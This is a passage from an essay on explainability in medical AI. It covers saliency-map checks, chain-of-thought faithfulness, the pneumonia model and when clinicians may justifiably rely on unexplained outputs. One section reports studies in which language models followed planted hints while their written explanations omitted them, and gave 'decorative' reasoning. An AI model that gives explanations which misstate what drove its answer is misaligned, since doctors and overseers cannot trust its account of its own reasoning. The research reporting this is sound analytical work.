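A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed testing for this by destroying what the network has learned and seeing whether the map changes. In one version, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. In the two-weight mole model, the slopes are the weights, 0.31 and 0.02, so replacing the weights would change the explanation.

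According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's weights or training data. So such a map might outline a mole neatly even when the network has learned nothing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the check's result depends on the images and the task. The study used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to respond to only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed on this task because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Failing the original check therefore doesn't rule out a method for every setting, and passing it shows only that the map responds to training, which is a low standard.

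Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays and compared their gaze with heatmaps, in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. On one of their measures, Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as one radiologist's gaze matched another's.

A larger comparison, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026), reported less favourable results. It tested whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that experts had outlined. Across 520 findings, the point fell inside that area 57.5% of the time with one network and 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the area 88.8% of the time.

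The results varied by hospital and by disease. The better network's hit rate was 48.7% on images from the hospital that supplied its training data, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% at two hospitals in Vietnam. The differences may not be due to the hospitals, because the three collections contain different findings and some mark them with outlines while others use boxes. At the training hospital, the network scored 96.4% for an enlarged heart, which is an easy target because the heart takes up so much of the image.

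When the map doesn't highlight the disease, it may be misrepresenting the network, or the network may really be using another part of the image, which is what a doctor would most want to know. Comparisons with radiologists can't show which is true. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the map represents the network accurately, since the network could be responding to a ruler while the map highlights the mole.

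Researchers therefore also test maps by changing the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a faithful map to show every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A tester can hide the highlighted regions and see how far the output falls, but the result depends on the size of the hidden pieces, what replaces them and which output the tester measures. The study also cites earlier work that removed the highlighted features, retrained the network and found that several methods ranked features little better than chance.

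*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combined three tests on chest X-rays. The first compared each map's overlap with the disease against its overlap with shifted and randomly placed boxes. The second measured agreement with radiologists' outlines. The third covered 256 small patches one at a time to find which ones affected the output. Image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. The vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in words, each failed at least one.

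The classifiers' success is good evidence that heatmaps can be faithful, but that evidence would not apply to a vision-language model that a hospital bought to replace them. None of these studies used photographs of moles, so the mole software's maker would have to run its own tests before the doctor could rely on the red patch.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out reasons in ordinary sentences, choosing each word on the basis of everything before it. In "chain of thought", the model writes a series of steps before its answer. With q for the question, c for the steps and a for the answer, the probability of the whole text is

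P(c, a | q) = P(c | q) × P(a | q, c)

The last factor shows that the steps are available when the model produces the answer, but not that they affect it. The question is available too, so the model might give the same answer whatever the steps contain. If the model writes the answer first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have influenced the answer.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) explains that training encourages models to write reasoning steps that read like rational argument. These steps give the model more room for computation and often improve its answers. But many products replace them with a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing", so a doctor may be reading a description of a text that was itself an uncertain guide to the computation.

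Two medical studies from 2025 gave early reasons to doubt the fidelity of models' explanations. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", and accuracy fell substantially in every model they tested. This result bears only indirectly on fidelity, because it concerns how models reach answers more than whether they describe the process truthfully. Ji and colleagues added misleading hints and found that no model combined high performance with good resistance to the hints and openness about them.

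Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested fidelity on a much larger scale, with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. In one case they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. The model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning steps and chose the same drug. Across the eleven models whose steps they could examine, 72.9% of such edits to severity, negation, age or sex changed neither the steps nor the answer.

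Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model that kept its answer was usually not mistaken. The written reasoning is the worrying part, because a faithful account of how a model handled a case should normally mention that the patient now has no fever. A model might take the change into account without writing it down, so Xu and colleagues ran two further tests. Deleting or corrupting reasoning steps left accuracy almost unchanged in most models, and models that answered without any steps typically did about as well.

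Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the reasoning misdescribes what did drive the answer. Most of their models were small, all the questions were multiple choice, and for the three commercial models they could compare only answers. Written steps add little when a model can recall the right drug, so the results might differ for long and unusual cases.

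Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 medical exam questions. The models had to quote a phrase from the question in each reasoning step. The researchers then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and ran the model again, and the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. This figure probably understates the influence of the quoted evidence, because if fever and chills both point to an infection, removing either one may not change the answer.

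They also report that blanking a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which they take as a sign that the models' explanations were rationalisations after the fact. That comparison is weak because, for ChatGPT, the first rate is based on only 8 wrong answers and the second on 92 right ones. The overall accuracy of all three models also fell slightly, by 1 to 5 points.

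Their experiment with hints is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the models' answers. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by at least 65 points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it just as readily. A doctor who typed "I think this is melanoma" into such a system might get back a list of medical reasons for melanoma and no sign that her remark had influenced the answer.

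*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) found that the written reasoning had a stronger effect on the answer. The study took the reasoning of two medical vision-language models, changed one clinical detail so that it implied a different answer, and checked whether the model gave that answer. When the edited text was presented as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in 33.3% of cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. When the same text was inserted as if the model had just written it, the figures rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. Swapping left and right had the least effect.

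These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, because a model may follow written reasoning that contradicts its first answer even if it didn't need its own written reasoning to reach that answer. Bhowal and Mahanta show that written reasoning can steer a model, but not that it produced the original answer. Their comparison also shows how much measured faithfulness depends on the method, since the same edits made LLaVA-Med look mostly unfaithful under one procedure and mostly faithful under the other.

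Research outside medicine has found the same problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews studies that shortened or paraphrased the reasoning steps or inserted mistakes into them, and reports that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. It also stresses that tests with hints cover only part of the question. In one approach it describes, the language model translates the question into a computer program, and running the program produces the answer, which makes that part of the process faithful by design. For a drug dose, a pharmacist could check the program line by line but still couldn't see why the model had translated the case that way.

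### What research on internal representations has added

Researchers can study the numbers inside a model, called its internal representations, instead of trusting the explanation it writes. So far this has contributed little to medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the fidelity of reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation. The review found no clinical study that measured how far a model's stated reasoning departs from its internal representations, or that altered those representations to test their effects.

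*Attention Without Grounding* describes earlier work that applied a sparse autoencoder to a medical vision-language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers linked one feature in the model's 17th layer to whether the model gave the same answer when they reworded a question. They then gave the model a small amount of targeted training, after which rewording changed its answers less often.

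A finding like this helps a developer repair a model, but it doesn't show a doctor why the model gave a particular answer about her patient. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents and test that interpretation.

### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

Babic and colleagues raise an objection to post hoc explanations that goes beyond the measured failures. They argue that the rationales these methods offer need not be the real reasons for an output. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the system. After an error, an investigator might have to piece together partial explanations of several components, none of which shows what actually happened. Babic and colleagues do accept post hoc methods as a way for researchers to generate hypotheses to test.

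In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the use of current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. They doubt that these methods can deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters expect.

Rudin's more fundamental objection is that a perfect explanation could replace the model, so any explanation that couldn't must be wrong somewhere. This is largely right about imitations meant to stand in for the whole model. If a large network happened to compute exactly the four risks in the sepsis table, the table would be a short and perfect explanation of it. The hospital should then use the table and drop the network, as Rudin would recommend.

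But an explanation doesn't have to be a substitute for the network. Suppose the mole software outputs 0.81 for the photograph with the ruler and 0.22 when the developer digitally replaces the ruler with skin. The statement "removing the ruler lowers the output from 0.81 to 0.22" is exactly true of the network and answers the doctor's question, even though it omits nearly everything about how the network works and nobody could use it to classify another mole. Rudin overlooks such explanations by treating omissions as errors.

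Her argument does show that developers must demonstrate an explanation's accuracy on the cases it is meant to explain. She imagines an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. In the invented mole population, the software flags 235 of 1,000 patients, so even a rule that never refers anyone agrees with it for 76.5% of all patients. An explanation with 90% agreement could make all 100 of its errors among the flagged patients, and would then be wrong for 43% of the people whose flags the doctor wants to understand.

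An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, an imitation of the mole software might match its outputs well by using the patient's age, when the network actually responds to sun damage in the photograph. A doctor comparing outputs would not notice the difference, but a developer could find it by changing the sun damage and leaving everything else alone.

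Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on other grounds. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements, and that medicine relies on them anyway. They also cite a study in which such explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In their view, this functional understanding helps doctors decide how much weight to give an output, particularly when combined with an institutional explanation of who built and tested the system. *Position: In Defense of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues that an incomplete explanation can be justified even when the stakes are high.

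The comparison with human experts is partly fair. A colleague can check the findings a pathologist lists without knowing what went on in the pathologist's mind. A concept model gives the doctor similar findings to check, while a heatmap gives only a location.

The argument from functional understanding still depends on fidelity. The Shapley bars for the sepsis score would lead a doctor to predict 30% where the score gives 20%, and a more detailed imitation could mislead her less noticeably. So the argument succeeds for explanations that someone has tested on the software they explain, with inputs like those it will receive. The mole software's company could alter the highlighted region in several thousand photographs, including some with rulers, and publish how often the flag disappears.

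## Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Suppose the developer has tested the flag and found that the mole's border produced it and the ruler played no part. The family doctor now has a faithful explanation, an account of how the model got from this photograph to this output. She still doesn't know whether to send the patient to a specialist. For that she needs a justification, meaning the reasons that make an action right for a particular patient. A "why" question can be a request for either. Müller points out that people who ask why someone made a decision want reasons and not only causes. In his view, explainable AI should currently aim to let people explain the decisions they base on a system.

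### A program that could explain but not justify

Swartout (1983) drew the distinction in *XPLAIN* while working on a program that advised doctors about the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis is hard to prescribe because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one, and high blood calcium makes it more dangerous. The program could print the steps it followed, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 instead of 1 when a patient's calcium was above 10. A doctor could follow these steps and still not learn why calcium should affect the dose.

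Swartout defines justifications as explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable by the principles of its domain, here medicine. He compares the program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used medical reasoning to write the program but had not stored that reasoning in it, because the program ran correctly without it.

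His solution was a second program that wrote the first one and recorded its reasons. Its domain model contained causal facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a life-threatening rhythm. Its domain principles were rules of practice, such as lowering the dose when a patient has a finding that makes the drug more dangerous. The second program searched the causal facts for findings that fitted this rule, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a dosing step for each. A doctor who asked why the new version asked for the calcium level would learn that high calcium and digitalis endanger the heart in the same way.

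High calcium is a good reason to lower the dose, but it doesn't determine by how much. Swartout's system prompted its developer to enter any numerical weights the program needed. The same reason applies to every patient with high calcium, and the doctor still has to decide whether something else about this patient matters more.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and doctors in specialist training try the old program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure. Others wanted a justification. For example, one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the digitalis dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A few didn't understand the program's questions, including one user who couldn't tell whether abnormal but unchanging kidney function counted as "stable". Swartout's new system could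 answer the first two kinds of question but not the third, though a definition of "stable" would have settled that user's question.

The mole network has no comparable record, because nobody derived its weights from medical principles. Any justification for acting on its output has to come from tests of its performance and from what the doctor knows about medicine and her patient.

### Justifying a decision and justifying the software

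A clinic also needs to justify using the software at all. Innani and colleagues define "justifiability" as whether people can reasonably defend both deploying a model and using its outputs, and they judge it by evidence on validation, fairness and regulation. They also report that a panel of 37 experts convened by ESMO, a European society of cancer specialists, considered performance and generalizability essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability only advisable.

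Deploying a model and using one of its outputs need separate justifications, though. Whether the clinic should buy the mole software depends on how it affects all the clinic's patients. If the software refers 235 of every 1,000 patients to a specialist and the local dermatologists can see only 100 of them, the clinic may be wrong to use it this way, even though each flagged patient has a good reason to go. And even if the clinic is right to buy the software, a doctor there may be wrong to rely on it for a blurred photograph.

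A clinician can have an explanation, a justified decision, both or neither. A doctor who lowers a digitalis dose because of high calcium, and knows how the two interact, has both. The family doctor who refers a patient because the software flagged a mole has a justification but no explanation, since a 19% chance of melanoma is reason enough for a specialist to look at it. She would have neither if she sent a patient home because the software did not flag a photo of a dark streak under a fingernail, a kind of lesion nobody had tested the software on. In the best-known example of an explanation without a justification, people could explain why the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk but should not have acted on that rating.

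### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s effort to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

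A less accurate system that learned readable rules found that asthma lowers the risk of death. One reason is the intensive care these patients received. Another, according to Caruana (2017), is that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The rule correctly explained why the system rated such a patient as low risk, but it did not justify sending him home without intensive care.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network's mistake about asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They still rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low risk too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

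Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable additive model, with tables for ten pairs of inputs, on data from the same project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The new model also rated asthma patients as lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

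Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die under the usual care, but 20% would die if doctors sent them home. The model correctly predicts P(death | asthma) = 5%. But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 20%, which the model was never trained to estimate.

Defenders of opaque models conclude that the prediction was right and the proposed use was wrong. They point out that treatment affected the outcomes of all patients in the data, not only those with asthma. A hospital could properly use the same predictions to find patients who are likely to die despite the usual care and may need more of it. These defenders would establish which question the data can answer, test the system on that question and restrict it to that use. They add that readable models are also risky, because a doctor who sees that a factor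 lowers the predicted risk may mistake it for a cause of the lower risk.

Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about causes. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) accepts that the original model is correct for a health insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. But he doesn't think accuracy tests are enough to reveal the problem. The patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so a model scored better on the test if it predicted that asthma patients would survive. He therefore thinks that people who use a model they can't read are "flying blind". *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* supports this by reporting that the project's neural network from the 1990s had probably also learned to rate patients with chest pain or heart disease as low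 risk, but the researchers recognised this only after seeing the readable model.

The defenders of opaque models seem right about what the error was. Someone who thought carefully about the data could have ruled out the proposed use without looking inside any model. But every outcome in the data depended on treatment, so this reasoning would have ended the whole project. To continue, the researchers had to find out which patients the model would endanger. The readable model allowed them to identify these patients without risking lives in a trial that used the score to decide who went home.

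A researcher could also have found the problem safely by changing "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes" in the neural network's input and seeing the risk fall. Doing the same for each of the other 45 inputs in the dataset would probably have exposed the problem with chest pain as well, though checking every pair would have taken 1,035 more comparisons. So the pneumonia case is strong evidence that someone has to examine what a model has learned before doctors act on it, but weaker evidence that the model must be readable.

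Reading the model also didn't show Caruana and colleagues how to repair it. They suggest removing the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The data can't show by how much, so the new value needs its own medical justification.

### From a probability to a decision

A prediction that answers the right question still doesn't settle what to do. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that reasoning about treatment needs premises about what is good for the patient as well as statistical ones. Some of these can go into a threshold. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, model a decision-maker who acts when

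p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed case

where p is the chance of disease. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and failing to act is a mistake with probability p, so the rule picks whichever has the lower expected cost.

Suppose the family doctor considers a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. She should then refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A flagged patient, at 19%, is well above this threshold, and an unflagged one, at 0.7%, is below it. An unnecessary urgent appointment does more harm because it makes another patient wait longer. If she considers a delayed diagnosis only three times as bad as a wasted urgent appointment, the threshold for urgency is 25%, and the flag alone doesn't justify an urgent appointment. The developer also had to weigh such harms when choosing the software's cutoff, so the word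 "refer" partly reflects a judgement that the doctor and her patient may not share.

Patients differ in what they object to in a treatment. Holm imagines a patient called Hannah who would find a certain treatment very bad because it would stop her from doing something important to her. She might also refuse a treatment for religious reasons. A frail man of 90 with a flagged mole might not want surgery whatever a specialist found, and a more accurate flag wouldn't change that.

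The decision also depends on the alternatives. Holm discusses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her about the side effects but not why the system ranked this option first. Holm takes this to show that shared decisions require an explanation of the output. But much of what the patient lacks is a comparison of how women like her have fared with each treatment, and a study could supply that without explaining the ranking.

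### Counting a finding twice

Doctors usually combine an AI's output with other evidence. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians using a system that recommends treatments, and those who found it most useful treated its output as evidence to consider alongside their own assessment. A clinician in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a study of a system for assessing infants, likewise valued that the system "adds to my overall assessment". But to combine the output with other evidence correctly, doctors need to know whether the output already reflects some of that evidence.

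Suppose the patient with the flagged mole also reports that it has recently changed, and suppose such a report triples the odds of melanoma. Before the flag, his chance of melanoma was 5%, or odds of 1:19. The flag multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, giving odds of 4.5:19, or a 19% chance.

The doctor can multiply by three again if the software used only the photograph, and the flag and the report are independent given the disease. Independence here means that people with melanoma report a change equally often whether or not the software flagged them, and that the same is true of people with harmless moles. The odds then become 13.5:19, a chance of about 42%. But if the software had already asked about changes, and the flag fully reflects the answer, multiplying by three would count the report twice, so the chance stays at 19%.

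With a threshold of 25%, the patient gets an urgent appointment in the first case but not in the second. The doctor therefore needs to know whether the software used the report. She can learn this from a list of inputs in the manual, even if nobody can tell her how the network weighs them.

A list of inputs doesn't always settle the matter. The general rule is

odds after both = odds before × P(flag | melanoma) / P(flag | harmless) × P(report | melanoma, flag) / P(report | harmless, flag)

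and the last fraction is what the report adds once the doctor has seen the flag. It can take different values, as these invented cases show:

| What the software does with the reported change | What the report adds | Odds of melanoma | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use it, and the flag is independent of it given the disease | × 3 | 13.5:19 | 42% |
| Doesn't use it, but the photograph shows some of the same change | × 2 | 9:19 | 32% |
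| Uses it, and the flag fully reflects it | × 1 | 4.5:19 | 19% |
| Flags everyone who reports a change | × 2/3 | 3:19 | 14% |

The second row is realistic because a mole that has changed may also look more irregular. In the last row, a reported change makes a flagged patient less likely to have melanoma. Suppose that 24 of the 50 people with melanoma report a change, as do 152 of the 950 with harmless moles. The software flags all 176 of them, along with 21 other people with melanoma and 38 others with harmless moles, so its overall accuracy is the same as before. Among flagged patients who report a change, 24 in 176 have melanoma, or 14%. Among the other flagged patients, 21 in 59 do, or 36%. A flag is weaker evidence of melanoma in patients who report a change because the software would have flagged them whatever their moles looked like.

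A doctor who knows only that the software used the report can't tell the third row from the fourth. She doesn't need the network's weights to distinguish them either, because the developer can publish how many flagged patients with a reported change turned out to have melanoma. But reliable figures require large studies, and the Swedish trial of a smartphone app included only 21 melanomas. In the mole case, the uncertainty affects only how soon the patient is seen, because even 14% is far above the 2% referral threshold.

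The starting odds can lead to the same mistake. If most of the patients whose moles this doctor photographs came to her because a mole had changed, the 5% already reflects much of what a patient's report of a change would add. She would then be wrong to triple the odds, even if the software had used only the photograph.

Agarwal and colleagues found double counting in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists' judgements overlapped with the AI's because both used the same image. In the model that best described the radiologists' answers, they treated the two as independent and also gave the AI's prediction too little weight. According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who gave it too little weight would still do better with the AI than without it, but ignoring the overlap can make their diagnoses worse. A list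 of inputs would not have helped much, because it would have shown the radiologists that they and the AI were using the same X-ray, but not how much of what they saw in it the AI had also picked up.

A doctor's own suspicion can also affect the output without being listed as an input. If the family doctor puts a ruler only beside moles that worry her, a flag triggered by the ruler reflects her own worry. Health records can have a similar effect. The additive pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients who had no result for one common blood test, and Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order it for people who look healthy. A doctor who takes a low score as confirmation that her patient looks well may be counting her own impression twice.

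A doctor using a language model may type her opinion in directly. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians' input can steer AI towards harmful recommendations as well as accurate ones (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*). If the doctor wants the system's answer to count as a second opinion, she should ask for it before she mentions melanoma.

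## The case that clinicians need an explanation

The family doctor can justify referring a flagged patient because the chance of melanoma is 19%, even without an explanation of the flag. Many clinicians would still want one. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians and found that 88% preferred explainable AI. But Diprose and colleagues didn't ask how much accuracy the physicians would give up for explanations, and the preference doesn't show that it is wrong for a doctor to rely on an unexplained output.

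### The Explanation View

Holm argues that she does do wrong, a position he calls the Explanation View. On this view, a clinician may justifiably use a black-box system's output in a medical decision only if someone offers her a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. His opponents hold the Validation View, that a clinician may use an output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. The views conflict over systems that have passed such tests but that nobody can explain.

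Anyone who holds the Explanation View therefore has to show that an accurate and reliable source may not be enough. Holm argues for this from evidence-based medicine, which means treating patients according to the best available research. It also requires clinicians to interpret that research, apply it to the patient's circumstances and tell the patient what they need to know to make an informed choice. Holm relies most on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. He objects to the opaque system that recommends removing both breasts because, if the doctor can't explain the recommendation, she and the patient have little to discuss.

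Holm's definition applies to every black-box output, but his defence of it is narrower. He accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough on its own, and he asks for more only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. These principles seem to matter much more for a choice between cancer treatments than for a mole referral, which commits the patient only to an examination.

Holm also answers the objection that a heatmap marks only an area, so clinicians tend to assume that the system responded to whatever they would have found important there. He suggests adding a sentence that names the feature. Later tests of language models, such as those by Xu and colleagues, give reason to doubt that such a sentence would be accurate, so developers would have to test it separately.

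### The argument in three steps

Holm doesn't number his premises, but the general argument for the Explanation View looks like this:

1. A clinician must be able to justify her decisions about a patient.
2. An unexplained output cannot serve as a reason in that justification.
3. Therefore, a clinician may not rely on an unexplained output.

The conclusion follows if relying on an output means treating it as a reason for the decision. A doctor who decided to refer a patient before seeing the flag doesn't rely on it in this sense. The dispute is about whether the two premises are true.

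### What clinicians must be able to justify

The main objection to the first premise is that clinicians often can't justify their decisions either. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of admissions to intensive care, which can involve intuition or implicit bias. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) reports critics' complaint that it is arbitrary to demand explanations from AI when human medical decisions are often opaque. According to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), about half of the recommendations in clinical practice guidelines rest on expert opinion alone.

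The requirement can exist even though, as these facts show, medicine often falls short of it. If a doctor cut out a mole on a hunch alone, her colleagues would object. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, likewise accept that doctors still often rely on experience, but deny that this excuses them from giving an explanation when one is possible.

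It is harder to say what a justification must contain. Evidence-based medicine requires a doctor to find the best evidence, appraise it critically, apply it and check how well this worked. Blackman and Veerapen argue that she can appraise the tests of an opaque system much as she would a drug trial, for example by comparing her patient's age and ethnicity with those of the people in the data. Holm adds that clinicians must understand the evidence they use because they are responsible for fitting a system's output into a fuller picture of the patient.

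"Understand" can mean that the doctor knows why the network flagged this mole, or that she knows what a flag shows about a patient like hers. The fuller picture requires only that she know what a flag shows, including whether it already reflects other evidence she is about to count. The first premise is true in this second sense of "understand", but it doesn't support the second premise.

### Laboratory tests and colleagues

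Doctors act on laboratory results every day without an explanation of each one. Amann and colleagues, who defend explainability, concede this. They describe a first-level explanation as an account of how a system reaches its results in general, which for a blood test means the chemical reactions involved. A second-level explanation identifies what mattered for one patient's result. They say that AI methods can often provide this second level, which laboratory tests can't. So if a blood test can be a reason for treatment, a result can be a reason without a second-level explanation.

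Defenders of the premise can reply that general knowledge of the chemistry makes up for this. For example, red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, so if they burst in the tube, the reading will be high even if the patient is well. Laboratory staff know this, so they check for burst cells and warn the doctor if they find any. Nobody has a comparable theory of the mole network. The developer's tests can identify conditions in which it fails, such as blurred photographs, but only conditions that someone thought to test.

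Some writers compare AI to MRI scanners, which most doctors use without understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque AI with practice guidelines, which doctors weigh against everything else they know. That comparison isn't perfect either, because a doctor can ask the people who wrote a guideline for their reasons.

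AI output may be more like a colleague's opinion. In interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), clinicians who were unsure about a mole compared consulting AI to asking a colleague for a second opinion. They disagreed about whether the AI had more expertise than they did, the same or less. A patient in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* (2024) rejected the comparison. He thought a second opinion had to come from a scientist or doctor who had looked at the data, and that an AI output was "just data", like a blood test.

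Doctors can also question a colleague. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, points out that when two equally experienced physicians disagree, they explain their reasoning to each other and may discover errors and blind spots. If a dermatologist calls the mole harmless, the family doctor can ask whether he noticed the dark spot at its lower edge. He might explain why the spot doesn't worry him, or look again and change his mind. His answer helps because it gives her something to check and because new evidence can change his opinion. The closest she can come to this with the mole software is taking another photograph.

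But doctors often act on a colleague's opinion without questioning it. A pathologist's one-line report of melanoma is a good reason to operate, even if the pathologist is unavailable to answer questions. Being able to question the pathologist matters when the doctor has a reason to doubt the report, such as a suspected mix-up of two samples in the laboratory.

So the second premise is false as a general claim. A narrower version is more plausible: if a doctor has a specific reason to doubt that a system's tested accuracy applies to her patient, she has only a weak reason to rely on the output until someone resolves the doubt. An explanation could resolve it, but a new photograph might work as well.

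Blackman and Veerapen would probably reject even this limited role for explanations. They argue that a clinician who has other knowledge about the case can use an unexplained output alongside it, while one who doesn't couldn't assess an explanation anyway. They overlook people who can assess an explanation without being able to make the diagnosis. A family doctor who can't tell whether a mole is a melanoma can still recognize a problem if the explanation shows that the model relied on a ruler in the photo.

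### When the doctor and the software disagree

Several further arguments for explanations don't depend on the second premise. One starts from peer disagreement, in which two equally competent people reach different conclusions. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) discusses a question from Grote and Berens about how much weight a clinician should give an algorithm's diagnosis when the two disagree. Amann and colleagues say explanations can resolve such disagreements whichever side is wrong, because the clinician can check whether the factors behind the output make medical sense. They add that this works mostly for systematic errors, such as those due to unrepresentative training data, and much less for random ones.

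Sometimes the numbers can settle the matter. Suppose that the family doctor, judging by eye, would suspect 80% of melanomas and 30% of harmless moles, and that her mistakes are independent of the software's. For the 1,000 patients in the mole case, this gives:

| Doctor | Software | Melanoma | Harmless mole | Chance of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Flag | 36 | 57 | 39% |
| Not suspicious | Flag | 9 | 133 | 6% |
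| Suspicious | No flag | 4 | 228 | 1.7% |
| Not suspicious | No flag | 1 | 532 | 0.2% |

If the software flags a mole that she thinks is harmless, the chance of melanoma is about 6%. That is above the 2% threshold for a referral, so she should refer the patient. She can decide this without an explanation, but she needs a study that recorded doctors' opinions before they saw the software's output. In real life the figures would differ, because she and the software are looking at the same mole and will tend to miss the same melanomas.

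If she is suspicious but the software flags nothing, the chance is 1.7%, so close to the threshold that a small error in any of the figures could change the decision. An explanation of that output could help if it is faithful and includes something she can check. A partial explanation would be enough if it revealed a decisive fault, such as the software giving no weight to the dark spot that worries her. But if she and the software both used the border and weighed it differently, she would learn from an explanation why her judgment and the output differ, but not which is right.

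Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose instead that the doctor's judgement should stand if she and the system agree, and that she should consult another physician if they disagree. Kempt (2021) acknowledges in a summary of the proposal, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, that doctors might wait for the system's answer and then fit their own diagnosis to it. One technical remedy is a system that responds only after the doctor has made her diagnosis.

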